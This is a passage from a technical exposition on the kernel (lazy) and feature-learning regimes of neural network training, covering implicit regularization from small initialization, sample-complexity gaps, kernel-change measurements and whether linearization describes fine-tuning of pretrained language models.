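To find it, suppose that the trained coefficients minimize some function Q among all coefficients that fit the data. At such a minimum the gradient of Q must have the form Zᵀν. This works if the derivative of Q with respect to βⱼ is cⱼ = arcsinh(βⱼ/2α²). Integrating gives

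Q_α(β) = α² Σⱼ q(βⱼ/α²), with q(z) = 2 − √(4 + z²) + z arcsinh(z/2)

Q_α is strictly convex, so it has only one minimizer among the coefficients that fit the data, and gradient flow ends there. Woodworth and colleagues assume that training fits the data. In this model, the assumption holds if Z has full rank, because the kernel never falls below its initial value.

The two limits come from the shape of q. For small z, q(z) is close to z²/4, so Q_α is almost proportional to the sum of squares Σβⱼ² when α is large, as in the linear regime. For large z, q(z) grows like |z| log |z|. The logarithm varies so slowly that Q_α is almost proportional to the sum of absolute values Σ|βⱼ| when α is very small.

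With the single training example x = 0, y = 1, the coefficients must satisfy β₁ + β₂/2 = 1. The sum of squares is smallest at (0.8, 0.4), and the sum of absolute values is smallest at (1, 0). Solving the sinh equation numerically shows how the trained function moves between these two solutions.

| Initial weight α | Trained function | Growth of the kernel's weight on cos x | Growth of its weight on cos 3x |
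|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.800 cos x + 0.200 cos 3x | 1.00 times | 1.00 times |
| 1 | 0.803 cos x + 0.197 cos 3x | 1.08 times | 1.02 times |
| 0.3 | 0.873 cos x + 0.127 cos 3x | 5.0 times | 1.7 times |
| 0.1 | 0.952 cos x + 0.048 cos 3x | 48 times | 4.9 times |
| 0.01 | 0.995 cos x + 0.005 cos 3x | about 5,000 times | about 50 times |

The last two columns show feature learning. The kernel gives feature j a weight proportional to uⱼ² + vⱼ² = 2α² cosh cⱼ, which grows fastest for the feature that requires the smallest coefficient to fit the example. From a small initialization, training amplifies this feature's weight far more than the other's, and the fast wave almost disappears.

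Here, small initial weights favour functions that use few features, not functions with low frequencies. With 2 cos 3x as the second feature, the trained function approaches the fast wave alone, as in the earlier example with squared coefficients.

### Exact, but not a distance between parameters

Q_α depends on the initialization but not on the data, so the impossibility results of the previous section do not apply to this model. Those results concern parameters, and Q_α alone does not determine the parameters because many pairs of uⱼ and vⱼ give the same βⱼ. But gradient flow keeps uⱼvⱼ equal to α², so we can define G to equal Q_α where the weights are positive and satisfy uⱼvⱼ = α², and infinity elsewhere. For every data set that training fits, the trained parameters are then the only minimizer of G among the parameters that fit the data. Like f = uvx, this model has an exact data-independent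 function although it is not linear in its parameters.

The function differs from the distance from initialization, although both have the same two limits. For α = 0.1, the interpolating solution nearest to the initialization is about 0.986 cos x + 0.014 cos 3x, at a distance of 0.900. Gradient flow ends at a distance of 0.908, with a cos 3x coefficient more than three times as large. Woodworth and colleagues found that the nearest solution approaches the smallest sum of absolute values at a polynomial rate as α shrinks, while gradient flow may need an exponentially small α to get close.

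The weights can also start at different sizes. For large α, a coefficient whose weights start larger gets a smaller penalty, just as the coefficient of a larger feature does in a linear model. For very small α, these differences no longer affect the result. Replacing the squares with higher powers, which corresponds to a deeper network, leaves both limits unchanged, but the penalty approaches the sum of absolute values faster as α shrinks, so a polynomially small α is enough.

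When only a few of the true coefficients are nonzero, training from a small initialization needs far fewer examples than training in the linear regime, as does training with label noise. But training is slower, because the gradients shrink to zero as the weights do. In the two-frequency version, the error initially decays at the rate 10α², which is 0.001 for α = 0.01.

### Scale and width in larger models

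The squared model enters the linear regime only when its initial weights are huge, which is not how people initialize networks, but a wide network can enter it with modest weights. Woodworth and colleagues studied this in a matrix written as a product UVᵀ, where U and V have k columns and random entries of size α. Each entry of the product is a sum of k random terms, so it has size σ = α²√k. Whether the model is in the linear regime, however, depends on the size of UUᵀ and VVᵀ, whose diagonal entries are about α²k = σ√k. As k grows, the model can therefore stay in the linear regime while its initial output shrinks to zero, provided that σ shrinks more slowly than 1/√k.

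They checked this by completing a 10 × 10 matrix of rank 1 from 60 of its entries. When α²k was well below 1, training produced a matrix whose nuclear norm was close to that of the true matrix. When α²k was well above 1, the unobserved entries hardly moved from their random initial values. Even when α²k is well below 1, the nuclear norm describes the result only approximately, since Razin and Cohen's counterexample rules out an exact description for some sets of observed entries.

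ReLU networks behaved similarly in their experiments. With one input and 10,000 hidden neurons, large initial weights gave curves resembling cubic splines, and the form of these curves depended on the relative scale of the two layers. Very small initial weights gave linear splines regardless of that relative scale. Linear splines also appear in the linear regime when the biases dominate the kernel, but here they appear because the kernel changes.

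In one MNIST experiment, a network with 5,000 hidden neurons was trained from a standard initialization multiplied by α. The test error was about 1.4% for α up to 2 and about 2.4% for α of 50 or more, although every network classified all training images correctly. Training only the output layer gave a test error of 2.7%. Most of the improvement over fixed random features therefore seems to come from the features learned in training. The standard initialization, α = 1, was close to the edge of the linear regime, which may be a good compromise between accurate predictions and fast training.

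### Learning from fewer examples

In *Regularization Matters*, Wei, Lee and colleagues (2019) proved that a fixed kernel can need far more data than a network that learns features. They constructed a classification problem with d input coordinates. When the label is 1, the first two coordinates are (1, 0) or (−1, 0), and when it is −1, they are (0, 1) or (0, −1). All four cases are equally likely. The other d − 2 coordinates are random signs unrelated to the label.

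Four ReLU neurons solve this problem exactly, because

max(0, x₁) + max(0, −x₁) − max(0, x₂) − max(0, −x₂) = |x₁| − |x₂|

and this equals the label. Wei and colleagues considered networks with at least four hidden neurons that minimize the logistic loss plus a very small penalty on the squared weights. With n examples, the share of new inputs that such a network misclassifies is at most of order √(d/n), so a number of examples proportional to d is enough for any fixed accuracy. By contrast, with fewer than about d² examples, every weighted sum of NTK functions centred on the training inputs misclassifies a constant fraction of new inputs, with high probability. This lower bound holds at infinite width and for any weights in the sum, so changing the loss or stopping early doesn't help.

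The counting argument from the section on frequencies suggests why the kernel needs on the order of d² examples. All inputs have the same length, and the label equals x₁² − x₂², which is a harmonic of degree 2. There are about d²/2 such harmonics, and a kernel that depends only on lengths and angles weights them all equally. This is only a heuristic, because the inputs aren't uniform on the sphere. Training can align a network's neurons with just the first two coordinates. For d = 1,000, the network needs thousands of examples and the kernel needs millions, up to constant factors.

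The theorem describes the best network under an explicit penalty rather than the one that training finds, so it doesn't concern implicit regularization. For infinitely wide networks with one hidden layer, Wei and colleagues proved that noisy gradient descent comes close to the minimum in polynomial time. They also trained networks on 200 examples with 20 inputs, starting from large weights. Without the penalty, few neurons switched between active and inactive on any example, as expected in the linear regime. With the penalty, the network moved farther and had higher test accuracy.

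The size of the difference on other data depends on the task. *Disentangling Feature Learning from Generalization in Neural Networks* (Göring, London and colleagues, 2025) compared networks with their NTK predictors as the training set grew. One task used staircase functions, such as x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃, in which each product builds on earlier ones. Beyond roughly 1,000 examples, the network's error was orders of magnitude lower than the kernel's. On CIFAR-10, a wide residual network and its kernel had similar learning curves up to about 10,000 examples. The linear description can thus be adequate for a small data set and fail for a larger one from the same source.

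### Measuring the departure from the linear regime

One can look for a network's departure from the kernel regime in its parameters, its kernel or its output. Parameter movement is the easiest to record but the least informative, because many small movements can add up to a large change in the output.

To measure how much the kernel changes, researchers often treat the initial and final kernel matrices as vectors and compute the cosine of the angle between them. The cosine is 1 if the final kernel is a multiple of the initial one. Ignoring this rescaling is reasonable because, under the squared loss, it affects only the speed of training. But the largest eigenvalues dominate the cosine, so it can miss changes that affect the learned function. In the squared model with α = 0.35, the initial and final kernels on the circle have a cosine of 0.99, yet the trained amplitude of the fast wave is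 0.14 instead of 0.20.

A large kernel change doesn't guarantee better predictions either. Göring and colleagues trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with true and with shuffled labels, and the kernel change was similar in both cases. It did differ with staircase functions, but multiplying the network's output by 100 removed the difference while the test error stayed about the same. The most direct test is therefore to train the linearized network on the same data and compare its outputs with the real network's on new inputs.

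According to *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026), the regime of an infinitely wide network depends jointly on the initialization scale, the learning rate and the width. For example, under the squared loss with a fixed kernel, gradient descent diverges if the learning rate exceeds 2 divided by the largest eigenvalue of K. If a network trains successfully above this threshold, its kernel must have changed.

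The gap between a network and its linearization starts at zero and takes time to grow. The 2019 comparison by Lee and colleagues is the standard illustration. *Position* (2026) summarizes the pattern as close agreement early in training, which improves with width and weakens as the features change. Bowman and Montúfar showed that a change in the kernel at time s affects a component's error at a later time t through the factor e^(−λ(t−s)), where λ is the component's eigenvalue. The effect of an early change therefore fades quickly in components that are learned quickly but persists in slow ones.

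With classification losses, training eventually leaves the linear regime if it continues long enough. Moroshko and colleagues studied the squared model under the exponential loss. Starting from a large initialization, the classifier first approaches the kernel's maximum-margin solution, then passes through the solutions that correspond to Q with smaller and smaller values of α. Training longer therefore has an effect like starting from a smaller initialization. Their proof assumes that the examples determining the margin do not change.

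### Fine-tuning pretrained language models

People usually adapt a language model to a new task by fine-tuning it, which means continuing to train an already trained model on a smaller data set. The linear description could be useful for fine-tuning even though the original training was far from linear, because the criterion of Chizat and colleagues includes the distance from the initial output to the target, and this distance is often small for a pretrained model.

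If fine-tuning is in the linear regime and uses gradient descent, it ends at the fit whose parameters are closest to the pretrained ones, and the kernel norm measures the change from the pretrained output. Pretraining has shaped the kernel, but the norm is fixed before fine-tuning begins. The pretrained output contains useful knowledge, so the part that remains after fine-tuning is no longer just noise. Most fine-tuning uses AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay, which can reach a different solution even in an exactly linear model.

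Most language models are transformers, in which a mechanism called attention lets each position in a text use information from others. *A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-random Initialization* (2026) proves that a sufficiently wide network with attention stays close to its linearization around the pretrained parameters. By contrast, Minoza, Medina and Ibañez (2026), in *Linearized Attention Cannot Enter the Kernel Regime at Any Practical Width*, found that a ReLU network came closer to its infinite-width kernel predictor as it got wider, but not when the inputs first passed through a simplified form of attention. They calculated a required width of more than 10²⁴ for MNIST. However, their attention step has no trainable parameters, and the calculation uses an upper bound on the kernel's deviation, so it gives a width that is sufficient but may not be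 necessary. The result is therefore weak evidence about transformers, and it doesn't concern fine-tuning.

The linear approximation is accurate for small updates. *Dynamics Reveals Structure* (2026) compared the first-order prediction with the actual change in Qwen3-4B-Instruct's raw score for the target word on 100 factual statements. The two agreed closely up to a step size of 0.01, but the prediction was no longer accurate at 0.1. *Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution* (2026) reports first-order errors of about 0.007 for DeepSeek-LLM-7B on two tasks.

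Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko (2026), in *First-Order Predictable but Pairwise Fragile*, examined nine transformers with 82 million to 7 billion parameters. They trained them with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes each pretrained weight matrix and trains two thin matrices whose product is added to it. After 300 steps on a mixture of five tasks, they moved the parameters along the loss gradient. For the median case in every model, the first-order term predicted the change in the loss up to the largest displacement they tested, 0.01. But the space spanned by the tasks' gradients rotated within 16 to 80 steps of training on a single task, and the order of two updates often affected the result.

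The rotation and the order effects can occur even when the kernel is fixed. In an exactly linear model, the gradient of the loss changes direction as the errors shrink at different rates, and updates for two tasks can interfere. These findings limit when the loss gradient can be treated as fixed, which is a stronger assumption than a fixed kernel.

A complete fine-tuning run is a harder test than one small update. In *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured the kernels of Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B during LoRA fine-tuning to classify the sentiment of financial texts. The size of each kernel changed, but its cosine with the initial kernel stayed above 0.99. Their theorem treats the change in size as a change in training speed and bounds the remaining deviation. For a cosine of 0.99, the bound is about 14% of the initial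 kernel's norm. This is small compared with the large eigenvalues, but not compared with the small eigenvalues of slowly learned components. In the squared model with α = 0.35, it is more than half of the smaller eigenvalue.

Kowsher and Chen (2026), in *Where You Backpropagate Matters*, measured parameters instead and found that the mean drift of the weights stayed below 0.011 in every parameter group during the fine-tuning of LLaMA-3-8B. They used a kernel analysis to predict that fine-tuning needs gradients through only a small share of the positions in a text, preferably the last ones if each position can use only earlier ones. This method matched or exceeded ordinary fine-tuning in nearly all of their tests and saved up to 19% of GPU memory. Its success suggests that the analysis is useful for designing training methods, but neither that success nor the small drift shows that the linearized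 model gives the right outputs.

In *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026) directly compared the real and linearized models for RoBERTa-base (125 million parameters). They trained it with LoRA and AdamW to judge whether sentences are grammatical (CoLA) and whether film reviews are positive (SST-2). A penalty of strength λ pulled the parameters towards their pretrained values, and was applied selectively so that it would not raise the training loss. The table gives the parameters' distance from their pretrained values, the gap between the outputs of the real and linearized models, and the real model's accuracy in percent.

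| λ | CoLA distance | CoLA gap | CoLA accuracy | SST-2 distance | SST-2 gap | SST-2 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.28 | 1.06 | 74.6 | 0.29 | 1.71 | 89.3 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 1.12 | 79.6 | 0.34 | 2.30 | 91.2 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 1.27 | 80.2 | 0.52 | 3.22 | 92.8 |
| 0 | 0.96 | 1.47 | 79.7 | 2.52 | 2.79 | 91.6 |

A moderate penalty reduced accuracy only slightly, so good solutions exist close to the pretrained parameters. The evidence that the linearized model predicts these solutions is weaker. On CoLA, the strongest penalty reduced the distance by 71% but the gap by only 28%. On SST-2, the gap was smaller without a penalty than at λ = 1, although the parameters had moved almost five times as far.

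The predicted probabilities also differed considerably. On SST-2 without a penalty, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models was 0.54. If this is an average per review in natural logarithms, it is equivalent to one model giving a class a probability of 99% and the other giving it about 55%. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues also proved an upper bound on the gap, but it keeps growing with training time, and even a very large λ doesn't bring it to zero. Their results support using linearization as a rough guide to fine-tuning this model, but not as a replacement for training it.
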